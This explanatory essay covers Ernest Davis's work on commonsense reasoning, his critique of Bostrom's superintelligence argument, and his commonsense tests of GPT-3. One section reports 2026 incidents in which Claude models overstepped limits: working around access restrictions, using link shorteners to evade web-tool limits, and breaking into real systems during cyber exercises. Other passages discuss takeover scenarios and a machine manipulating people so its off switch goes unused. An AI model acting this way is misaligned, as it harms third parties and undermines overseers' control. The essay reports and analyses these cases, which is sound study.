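# Ernest Davis on common sense, superintelligence and language models

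## What does Davis mean by common sense, and why does he think AI needs it?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has worked for some four decades on how to give machines common sense. He joined NYU in 1983, received his doctorate from Yale in 1984, and published a textbook, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, in 1990. The textbook led the psychologist Gary Marcus to seek him out, as the two recall in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (2025). They have written together since at least 2013, mostly journal papers and newspaper articles, along with one book for general readers, *Rebooting AI* (2019).

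Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, space, time and people that nearly every adult draws without training. The knowledge behind it is so ordinary that people seldom state it. In *AI's hardest problem?* (2019), Marcus and Davis give as examples that people don't like losing their money and that you can keep your money in a wallet and the wallet in a pocket. AI researchers have worked on commonsense reasoning almost since the field began. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was already working on it in 1959.

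Davis and Marcus open *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by asking whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. They grant that these questions seem silly but argue that practical programs constantly run into similar ones. In June 2015, Google Translate correctly translated "The electrician is working" into German. When Davis and Marcus inserted a few words between "electrician" and "working", the German meant that the electrician was functioning properly, as a telephone might. The program had relied on which words tend to appear close together, which didn't help once the words were separated. A robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach at the bottom of a wineglass should not pour the wine, even though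 its programmer is unlikely to have anticipated the cockroach.

### A beetle in a cup

Davis's most detailed example comes from *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, a 2017 paper he wrote with Marcus and Frazier-Logue about boxes, bottles, bags and other containers. In the example, a beetle is crawling on the inside of a cup. Wendy traps it by putting her hand over the top, carries the cup outside and dumps the beetle on the lawn.

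At the start the cup is open and the beetle can leave by the top. Once Wendy's hand is in place, hand and cup together enclose a space, and every path out runs into one or the other. The reader needs this fact about space and also some knowledge of objects, namely that a beetle cannot pass through china or skin and that the cup will keep its shape. The reasoning also involves time, because a beetle moves continuously and cannot vanish from the cup and reappear on the doorstep. So the beetle goes wherever the cup goes. When it lands on the grass, which it could not do with the cup still covered, the reader concludes that Wendy took her hand away first, even though the story never mentions it.

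A reader can follow the story without knowing the dimensions of the cup or Wendy's route to the lawn, or even being sure whether a beetle is an insect, a worm or a small jellyfish. This is the "radically incomplete information" in the paper's title. The ability to reason with such gaps starts early. According to experiments cited in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022), infants of two and a half months already understand that an object cannot go into a closed container.

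### Writing it down in logic

Davis belongs to a tradition that tries to state such knowledge explicitly. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2017) describes how researchers write everyday facts as statements in a logical language, and a program then reasons by deriving further statements from them. The method in the container paper was to collect problems with obvious answers, describe a simplified world in which they arise, and write axioms that are true of that world and strong enough to yield the answers.

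The simplest result is that a thing inside a rigid closed box stays there. In lightly adapted notation, the starting facts are:

- `RigidObject(Box)`: the box keeps its shape.
- `CContained(Ta, Stuff, {Box})`: at time Ta, the stuff is inside a closed cavity of the box.
- `Lt(Ta, Tb)`: Ta is earlier than Tb.

The conclusion is `CContained(Tb, Stuff, {Box})`: the stuff is still inside at Tb. The proof first uses an axiom about rigid things, which guarantees that the cavity persists and travels with the box. A second axiom covers anything that moves continuously and is inside such a cavity at one time and outside it later: somewhere in between, it must have overlapped the container. But a third axiom forbids two different objects ever to overlap:

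`p ≠ q ⇒ DR(Place(t,p), Place(t,q))`

Here `Place(t,p)` is the region that object p fills at time t, and `DR` means that two regions do not overlap. The stuff therefore never got out. SPASS, a program that searches for logical proofs, verified the inference.

Proving something this obvious in logic has some advantages. The same proof works backwards, so if the stuff was inside at Ta and is outside at Tb, the box was not rigid. The conclusion also holds whatever further information is added, such as that the box was tossed in the air or that there are fifty more objects of unknown shape. Davis and colleagues contrast this with a physics engine, the kind of simulator that video games use. The logical proof also shows that sand stays in a closed can when you shake it, whereas a simulator needs the shape and position of every grain and must then trace every collision.

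They also wanted axioms general enough to apply to cases that look nothing alike. Water in a lidded tea kettle can come out only through the spout, and they treat the kettle like the box, with an imaginary cork in the spout completing the container. Marcus (2020) emphasizes in *The Next Decade in AI* that none of the axioms is specific to kettles.

Formalizing common sense about containers takes a lot of work. The theory has 72 axioms and 78 definitions, and it takes about 300 steps to prove that a person can drop a small object into an open container and withdraw the hand. The Wendy example is not among the five inferences that the paper proves, and her hand would not count as a lid, because the axiom for a box with a lid requires the lid to be something other than the person doing the carrying. Davis and colleagues put the work at three person-months and guessed that 200,000 axioms might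 take 250 person-years, though the rate they give implies about 330. They thought the effort "feasible" and "indispensable", but admitted that nobody knew how much of common sense 200,000 axioms would cover. They had not built a working reasoner on the theory. Five years later, *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* still described research on containers as mostly theoretical, and reasoning about flexible ones such as string bags as unexplored.

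### Why it went so slowly

By 2015 researchers had good theories of four areas of common-sense reasoning: sorting things into categories, ordering events in time, tracking the effects of actions, and working out whether one quantity rises or falls when another changes. Davis and Marcus listed five obstacles to progress beyond these areas.

The first problem on their list is that hardly anyone had studied how ordinary people reason about living things or social institutions, so there was little to encode. The second is that situations that seem simple turn out to have complicated logic. In *The Godfather*, a film producer named Woltz finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers see at once that Hagen arranged this and foresaw that Woltz would realize Hagen meant to show him that he could be killed just as easily. Following the scene means understanding mental states nested three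 deep. Logicians could model what poker players know about each other's cards, but they had no workable model of a teacher trying to figure out what the students don't understand.

A third difficulty is that most everyday conclusions are only plausible. People reason from typical cases, from similar cases, and from the lack of information to the contrary, and no theory combined all of these. The container paper avoids this difficulty by proving only what holds without exception in its simplified world, which is also why it covers so little.

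The fourth obstacle is the "long tail", the enormous number of situations that are each very rare. A Google search in June 2015 found no instance of the phrase "moldy blueberry soda", yet any English speaker understands it. A program that handles the common cases will therefore improve quickly at first and then stall at a mediocre level. Finally, it is hard to know how general a rule should be. For example, it is unclear whether the rule about pins and carrots should also cover a spade in the ground, a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, or a pin in water, where the hole fills at once.

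Davis and Marcus add another reason, which has more to do with people than with logic. A limited amount of common sense isn't very useful, because it fails in rare cases, and the benefits come only when most of the work is done. Software projects that produce useful results at every stage attract effort more easily.

The main exception was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 as a ten-year project to encode by hand the knowledge a reader needs to understand 400 encyclopedia articles. Its public version of 2012 held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts. Davis and Marcus found it very difficult to tell from outside what Cyc had achieved, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Collecting knowledge automatically from the web also had problems. One system, NELL, had gathered 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem". Davis and Marcus also criticized Davis's own side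 of the field, where more than a thousand papers on qualitative spatial reasoning had produced very little that applied to any commonsense problem a person might meet. They doubted that any one method would be enough, and asked for standard tests and attempts to combine the approaches.

### *Rebooting AI*

By the time *Rebooting AI* was published, deep learning had come to dominate the field. Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. *Rebooting AI* argues that this approach would not produce trustworthy machines by itself. The book's claims about AI's abilities describe the systems of 2019.

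Marcus and Davis argue that people readily project minds onto things, as when they call a car cranky, and can easily make the same mistake with a computer that answers questions. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, they also think developers err by treating success in a closed setting such as chess as a step towards the open world, where conditions vary endlessly. Companies and journalists had their own reasons to exaggerate each advance, and failures were easy to overlook because mistakes in the early uses, such as a bad book recommendation, did little harm. Marcus and Davis therefore worry that people will hand power to unreliable systems.

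The technical complaint is that deep learning picks up only correlations. A network can learn to label photographs of Siamese cats and of the baseball player Derek Jeter. Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, point out that a picture with two Siamese cats is unremarkable while a picture with two Derek Jeters is a fake, and that the labelling task doesn't teach the network this difference. They describe the same problem with language in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, an extract from the book published in *WIRED*. They asked Google Talk to Books, a tool that answered questions with passages from a huge library, where Harry Potter met Hermione Granger. Six of the 20 passages were about Harry Potter, one mentioned Hermione, and none gave the answer. Such errors are hard to repair because engineers cannot find the faulty line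 in a network as they can in an ordinary program. They can only retrain it on more examples of whatever went wrong, which doesn't make it more reliable on the next unusual case.

As a remedy, Marcus and Davis wanted systems that start out with the concepts of time, space and causality. A child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out what the holes are for, and they wanted machines that could likewise relate an object's shape to its use. In their book, they also argued that a machine should have several specialized components, as the brain does, and should combine built-in frameworks of knowledge with learning from large amounts of data, so they were not proposing to replace neural networks with hand-written axioms. They said more about what to build in than about how to join it to a network, and they conceded that even building it in was a serious unsolved challenge.

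### Would common sense emerge on its own?

The opposing view was that common sense didn't need to be built in, because a large enough network would learn it from enough data. This was expected above all of a language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next and usually trained further to answer questions and do tasks. There is a good case for this view. Representing where the beetle is helps a model predict how Wendy's story continues, so training on prediction rewards whatever internal machinery keeps track of such things. Writers rarely state that cups hold beetles, but billions of sentences depend on facts of that kind. More text also covers more of the long tail, where hand-coding fails. And children learn without being given axioms. The container paper itself allows that learning from seeing and handling the world "must ultimately be possible", since children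 manage it, though it calls for analyzing what a machine has to learn before setting it to learn.

When Marcus and Davis tested the language model GPT-3 in 2020, they found that it often misunderstood basic reality in ludicrous ways. In the January 2025 essay, they granted that newer models no longer made those particular mistakes but said the models made others. For example, one model's answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. Marcus and Davis argued that developers could fix any single example, but new ones kept appearing because no one had found a robust solution.

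Marcus and Davis rejected physical simulation and video generation as routes to common sense for similar reasons. Physical simulation works only when the task is prediction, the physical model is accurate, the measurements are available and a precise answer is useful. Everyday problems often fail to meet one of these conditions. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora produced faulty clips of a person blowing out a candle, though some in the industry had credited them with understanding physical reality. Marcus and Davis also cited a new test of AI agents on 175 office tasks, in which the best model finished 24 percent. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

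These examples are decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable, but weaker evidence for the cause that Marcus and Davis assign. One would expect a steady supply of new errors if networks cannot acquire common sense from data, but also if they were acquiring it gradually and had some way to go. Tracking whether the errors become rarer and harder to find would help distinguish between these explanations. No one had built the kind of system Marcus and Davis recommended, so the models could not be compared with one. However, they did predict in the essay that AI agents would "not work well until major progress is made in common sense", and said that this progress might require wholesale changes in how researchers approach AI.

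## What did Davis find wrong with the argument that superintelligence threatens humanity?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argues that a machine with roughly human ability might soon become a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every area that matters. A machine that can do AI research can work on improving itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The result could be a rapid rise in machine ability, called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that more resources help with almost all of them. A superintelligence that only wanted to make paperclips, or to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would therefore have reason to take what people need to live, even if it bore them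 no malice. Bostrom sets no date for any of this, but he concludes that people must work out how to give such a machine acceptable goals before anyone builds it.

Davis argued that superintelligence was not close because machines lacked common sense. He also objected that Bostrom's argument has gaps even if machines reach human-level intelligence.

### Why superintelligence looked far off

Davis drafted the first objection in October 2013 for an *ACM Ubiquity* symposium on the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence. The magazine published the symposium in 2014. *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) examined what the best research programs of 2010 and 2011 could do. One program sorted pictures of birds into ducks, herons, hawks, owls and songbirds with about 40 percent accuracy. Another searched for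 pictures that matched a phrase. When it was set to find half of the matching pictures, all of its picks for "horse and rider jumping" were correct, but fewer than one in twenty of its picks for "dog lying on sofa" were. Accuracy on such tasks tended to level off well below human performance, and raising it from 60 to 62 percent could take months.

Reasoning about the real world was harder still. The question-answering system Wolfram Alpha could calculate the distance from Jupiter to Mars on a day in 1604. It also had all the formulas needed to work out whether a lunar eclipse ever comes one day before a solar eclipse, but it couldn't combine them to get the answer. The answer is no, because the moon is full during a lunar eclipse and new during a solar one.

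Davis saw little reason to believe that these limits would last another couple of decades, and even less to believe that they wouldn't. He compared the pursuit of human-level AI to fusion power and the search for extraterrestrial life, as a gamble with large potential benefits. He considered it very unlikely that more computing power, more data and gradual improvements would radically change the situation without a conceptual breakthrough.

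He also doubted that a superintelligence could do without these human skills. Most visions of the singularity involve mastery of science and technology, and Davis thought a machine that could not handle the eclipse question could not understand science. He granted that it may be unfair to judge computers by vision and language, just as it would be unfair for bees to judge people by their ability to find pollen. He also considered whether a machine of modest intelligence might first make itself smarter and then solve the remaining problems of AI, but he had seen nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that the field was close to this or even moving towards it.

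### Intelligence as a single quantity

Davis made the second objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in January 2015. He praised the book's opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence, but attacked four assumptions in the rest of the book.

Two replies soon followed. The first, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no significant misrepresentation of Bostrom. The second came on 6 February 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that shares many of Bostrom's concerns. Rob Bensinger probably wrote it, since a commenter on the forum had mentioned that he was preparing MIRI's reply. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, as it was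 titled, objects that Davis attributes to Bostrom stronger claims than Bostrom makes.

Davis's first target is the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity with no practical upper limit. It comes from Bostrom's model of how fast a machine would improve:

`dI/dt = O / R`

Here `I` is the system's intelligence and `dI/dt` is the rate at which it improves. `O` is optimization power, the effort applied to improving the system, and `R` is recalcitrance, how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose that the machine does the research on itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence (`O = cI`), and that recalcitrance stays constant. Then:

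`dI/dt = (c/R) × I`, which gives `I(t) = I(0) × e^((c/R)t)`

This is exponential growth, in which intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If optimization power rose faster, say with the square of intelligence, the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. One of Bostrom's curves does this after 18 months, though he adds that its assumptions would fail as the machine approached the physical limits of computing.

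Davis objected that Bostrom's conclusion depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argued that without it the case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence becomes much weaker. Processing speed and memory size are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

The following illustration is not Davis's own, but it shows how much can change with two abilities instead of one. Let `P` be skill at programming and `E` be judgment about which experiments are worth running. If research needs both, the weaker one sets the pace:

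`dP/dt = k × min(P, E)`

Suppose programming skill, `P`, starts at 1 and doubles every year for as long as judgment, `E`, is larger (so `k` is about 0.69 per year). Suppose `E` starts at 4 and rises by 1 a year. Programming skill overtakes judgment during the third year, and from then on it grows roughly with the square of time. After ten years it is about 59, compared with 1,024 if it had kept doubling. After twenty years it is about 190, compared with more than a million.

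The forum post agrees that Bostrom should have considered models with several dimensions, but argues that takeoff would still be fast unless every ability that matters for self-improvement hits a roadblock. That condition is too strict if the abilities cannot replace one another, since in the example a single slow one holds everything back. But if skilled programming could make up for poor judgment, or if the machine could quickly improve its judgment too, growth would be rapid again.

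MIRI points out that Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and doubted that a single score would be informative. He wrote that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. MIRI prefers an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. Chalmers argues that if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build still better programmers, and other reasoning abilities may rise along with programming. This version avoids Davis's criticism, but only by leaving open whether self-improvement accelerates or keeps stalling, and whether the other abilities keep up. MIRI lists both among the questions that matter most. The equation can't be used to settle either one, so Davis was right that it offers little support for a fast takeoff.

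His related point about speed is weaker. Bostrom thinks that a machine with human intelligence could become superintelligent by running faster and growing larger. Davis replied that "all that running faster does is to save you time", because a slower machine can do the same things if you are willing to wait, but a rival may not wait. Bostrom considers it physically possible for a machine to run a million times as fast as the human brain, and MIRI calculates that scientists running at that speed would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and some 2,700 years in a day. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, building it could set the pace. The physical work would then correspond to the slow ability in the example, and people would have more time to notice what was happening.

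### What AI now contributes to AI research

AI systems now do a substantial amount of AI research, so Davis's 2013 remark that the field was not heading that way no longer holds. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a study of how much its coding agents speed up its own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

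METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

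Bostrom's feedback loop is therefore operating to some degree. A single measure of intelligence would hide unevenness like the gap between 79 and 25 percent. That unevenness would prevent an explosion only if the weak areas held back everything else, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davis and his critics disagreed about whether it will compound, and one doubling of the pace is not enough evidence to settle the question.

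### The elephant and the mouse

Davis's second objection is to the assumption that much more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the world. Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us what a human is to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were instead what an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

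The forum post objects that the elephant example confuses intelligence with brain size. MIRI adds that Bostrom is concerned with intelligence as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. But if intelligence is defined that way, it is trivial that more of it brings more power, and the question becomes whether better AI research will produce that ability. MIRI's more useful reply is that a digital mind can be copied, edited and run at enormous speed, and that mammals don't differ from one another in these ways, so comparing animals reveals little about the size of the gap. The elephant example does show that a larger brain may not be enough, but it is poor evidence about a machine that can make many copies of its best engineer.

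Third, Davis objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. In Bostrom's scenarios, as Davis describes them, it easily outwits eight billion people who object to being enslaved or exterminated. Davis sees the same assumption in Bostrom's hopes for a good outcome, in which a superintelligence virtually eliminates the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and ends war by ruling the world. Davis presents these predictions as obviously excessive but, as the forum post fairly points out, never explains why they are wrong.

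MIRI replies that Bostrom never speaks of omnipotence and that his argument doesn't need it, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has clear limits. This leaves Bostrom with less to prove, but it assumes that the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, which was the point in dispute. The forum post also points out that no government or corporation has ever taken over the world, which is a difficulty for Bostrom. He answers that large organizations suffer from bureaucracy and from members with their own interests, whereas the parts of an AI could all share one goal. Even so, a single AI might face rivals of similar ability. According to the forum post, a company with a potion that made its employees work ten times faster would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a competitor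 bought it.

### Borrowing a conscience from the dead

Davis spent the most effort on the fourth target, the belief that giving a machine ethics is much harder than giving it intelligence. Bostrom had stressed that a programmer must define moral terms in machine operations and memory addresses, and had used the complexity of computer vision to show how difficult this would be. Davis pointed out that computer vision is itself a central problem of AI, which Bostrom assumes people will solve. He considered an understanding of present-day human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need this understanding to follow stories and to manipulate people as Bostrom feared, since someone who seems completely amoral manipulates others badly. Davis found it hard to see what would stop engineers from making a machine behave morally if it understood morality.

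Davis proposed that the designers choose a group of admirable people who have died, and whom the AI knows from their biographies, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead so that the AI cannot change their opinions. Davis thought the rule was easy to explain, fairly well grounded in fact, and similar to one of the ways people acquire a moral sense. He meant it as a minimum that would prevent extermination and enslavement, not as a guide to everyday decisions. It would work only with an AI with very powerful understanding, but he said the same of all Bostrom's solutions.

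Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence might find a better morality than ours. Davis considered this unnecessary and very dangerous, because the machine might conclude that humans are vermin and replace them with a worthier species. Even if the true theory of morality required this, he thought people would be entitled to resist. He would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. His rule protects people only if the designers choose the right dead people for the machine to follow. The choice of 1700 is therefore awkward, since many people whom Europeans admired at that time accepted slavery.

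The forum post is more favorable to the proposal than one might expect and says it should be part of the discussion. It adds that the chosen people need not be dead, because the rule could refer to what living people thought in 2015. Its main objection is that the designers would have to extrapolate and combine opinions on questions those people never considered, such as whether to send tiny robots to relieve wild animals' pain. The rule might also miss indirect routes to harm. An AI that avoids immoral acts could still build a second AI with slightly weaker safeguards, because many people would call that foolish but not immoral.

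MIRI argues that an AI could understand human morality without obeying it, just as people can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. MIRI also argues that if programmers install Davis's rule before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "preference" in code themselves. If they wait and ask an intelligent AI to interpret the rule, they need some other reason to trust its answer. Errors in vision show up quickly and make a machine less capable, but errors in ethics are harder to detect and may leave its power intact.

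Part of this has turned out better than MIRI feared, because developers now give language models rules in ordinary words and don't have to define each term in code. But models do not always follow the rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the harm minimal. A more serious case occurred when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went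 beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

These cases give MIRI qualified support. A model that finds a way around a limit has evidently noticed it, but may have treated it as a technical obstacle rather than a rule. Four other incidents are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude broke into real systems after its instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, so it may have believed it was harming no one. A search of about 481 million transcripts found those four incidents and nothing else as serious. Models seem to follow their rules most of the time, but the exceptions count against Davis's view that good understanding would leave no technical difficulty.

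### Off switches and limits on research

Davis thought advanced AI could do harm. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons. He also proposed that any machine that tends to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot reach or block. An objection in the forum post is that a machine capable of manipulating people could behave well until nobody was able or willing to use the switch.

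Davis went further on research, with no objection to restrictions that would halt AI work "far short of human intelligence". These would be in the spirit of the restrictions that biologists agreed on in 1975 at Asilomar, California, for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He rejected Bostrom's view that quasi-omnipotent machines are part of our future and that we can only try to give them good principles. The forum post described this as welcome common ground.

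This position was easy for Davis to hold in 2014 because he expected that such restrictions would not need to affect any actual research in the foreseeable future. That expectation, which came from his first objection, looks much less plausible now that AI systems carry out research tasks themselves. Someone who shared his willingness to stop short of human intelligence would have to decide today where to stop.

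The danger Bostrom describes comes from a machine that is extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal. In *Rebooting AI*, Davis and Marcus worried about what happens when people trust a mediocre machine. The 2026 incidents partly fit both descriptions, since the models were skilled enough to get into real systems but too unreliable to stay within the limits of a test.

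## What did Davis's commonsense tests find, and did the failures last?

Davis's argument that AI needs common sense depends on being able to tell whether a machine has any. The first test he helped to build uses pronouns. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis of 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is Levesque's own:

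- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Readers get both right without having to think about it, presumably because they know that an object won't fit in a container smaller than itself. A simpler rule, such as "pick the nearest noun", gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets one of them wrong. Since the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, the rule scores about 50 percent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, if a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could pick the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

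Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the work was slow because both versions of a schema have to sound natural and many promising ideas fail on a detail. For example, Davis gave up on a pair of sentences about Tom's books being full of mistakes because people speak of foolish mistakes far more often than of foolish books.

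The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference, with a $25,000 prize for a system that scored at least 90 percent. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that six systems attempted a first round of 60 pronoun problems, most of them from published books and articles. The best system got 29 right, or 48 percent. Two of the six would have reached 58 percent without errors caused by unexpected punctuation in the input file. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz also tested a larger pool of questions on 21 people, and 91 percent of the answers matched the intended ones (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016). The organizers had reserved the actual Winograd schemas for a second round, which they never held because no system qualified.

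Machines caught up within three years. One system scored 57.1 percent on Davis's collection in 2018. A system by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, scored 72.5 percent in May 2019, and one by Sakaguchi and colleagues scored 90.1 percent that November. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) identifies this last system as RoBERTa, a neural network trained on a large amount of text and then trained further for the task.

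### Why passing proved so little

The designers had believed that a program would need common sense to pass, but Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, concluded that this belief was wrong. Word association is enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences that researchers usually use, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. But a program that solved only those 37 and guessed on the rest would score about 57 percent, so the flawed questions cannot explain a score of 90 percent.

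An experiment by Elazar and colleagues, described in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, provides better evidence. When they corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues in the wording, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. However, their analysis covered systems specially trained on this kind of question, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to later models without such training.

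Kocijan and colleagues also doubted that success with pronouns carries over to anything else. A person uses the same facts about size to work out the pronoun in the trophy sentence, to pack a box, and to program a robot that loads containers, but a network might have learned to use them only for pronouns. The collection also left out a great deal, with hardly anything about crafts or farming and only one schema about what people think other people know.

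The objection to the test predates machines passing it, though it looks bad that the designers disowned it afterward. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. Later evidence supports a modest version of his warning, that a high score does not settle whether a machine has common sense.

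Other tests had similar weaknesses. Sakaguchi and colleagues had paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems in the style of Winograd schemas, and many of these did not meet Levesque's conditions. By the time of the paper on the challenge's defeat, Davis had listed 157 commonsense benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare AI systems. In his survey *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), he concluded that such benchmarks are often flawed and leave many aspects of common sense untested. Almost none let a system answer in its own words, because free answers are hard to grade automatically. Anyone who writes an answer key also has to assume that everyone has the same common sense, but people differ enormously in what they find obvious.

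### Grape juice and other poisons

Davis and Marcus had meanwhile been testing language models less formally, by giving them the beginning of a short story and judging how they continued it. In August 2020 they tried this on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them.

In one story, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When bleach replaced the grape juice, GPT-3's continuation had the drinker in the hospital, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. GPT-3's answers apparently followed the outline of a poisoning story and depended too little on what was in the glass.

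Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 results, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question that the game answered reasonably and didn't record how many they dropped. The results therefore show that a determined questioner could find plenty of mistakes, but not how often GPT-3 made them in ordinary use.

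### "A bigger clever pattern-matcher"

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) says in *My Bet* that tests like these follow a predictable cycle. In his account, someone, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks that a new AI fails and argues that they require true intelligence. Then a larger model does them, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones. Alexander gave an updated GPT-3 six of the questions that the original had failed, and scored it at 4.5 out of 6. In one of its new answers, the drinker takes a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste of cranberry.

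Alexander also thought that bad phrasing caused many of the remaining errors. In one prompt, someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and the text breaks off at "My keys are now". He pointed out that people who say this usually mean that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 correctly placed them on the table in the bar. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another fix. Its author introduced the questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers even silly questions correctly, and GPT-3 handled them well. Phrasing matters because a model that has learned to continue text may continue an odd story oddly even if it could answer a plain question.

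The title of *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) suggests a more suspicious explanation, that OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand. When Alexander retried Marcus's questions for GPT-2, the previous model, he had checked for this by testing a similar new question alongside each original. He found no sign of cheating.

Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in June with *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, which tested text-davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3, on 80 questions, nearly the whole original set. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. Its answers turned into nonsense much less often than the earlier version's, but the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. They objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, one question described six frogs on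 a log, then had two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

Davis and Marcus were right about Alexander's sample, but their own comparison was also rough. They ran each question once, used different settings from those of 2020, and could easily have got a five-point difference by chance. They also graded strictly. In one story, a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for the soup. GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, but added that you might ask for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. They marked this as a failure because of the fork. Around the same time, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis described another batch of his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically".

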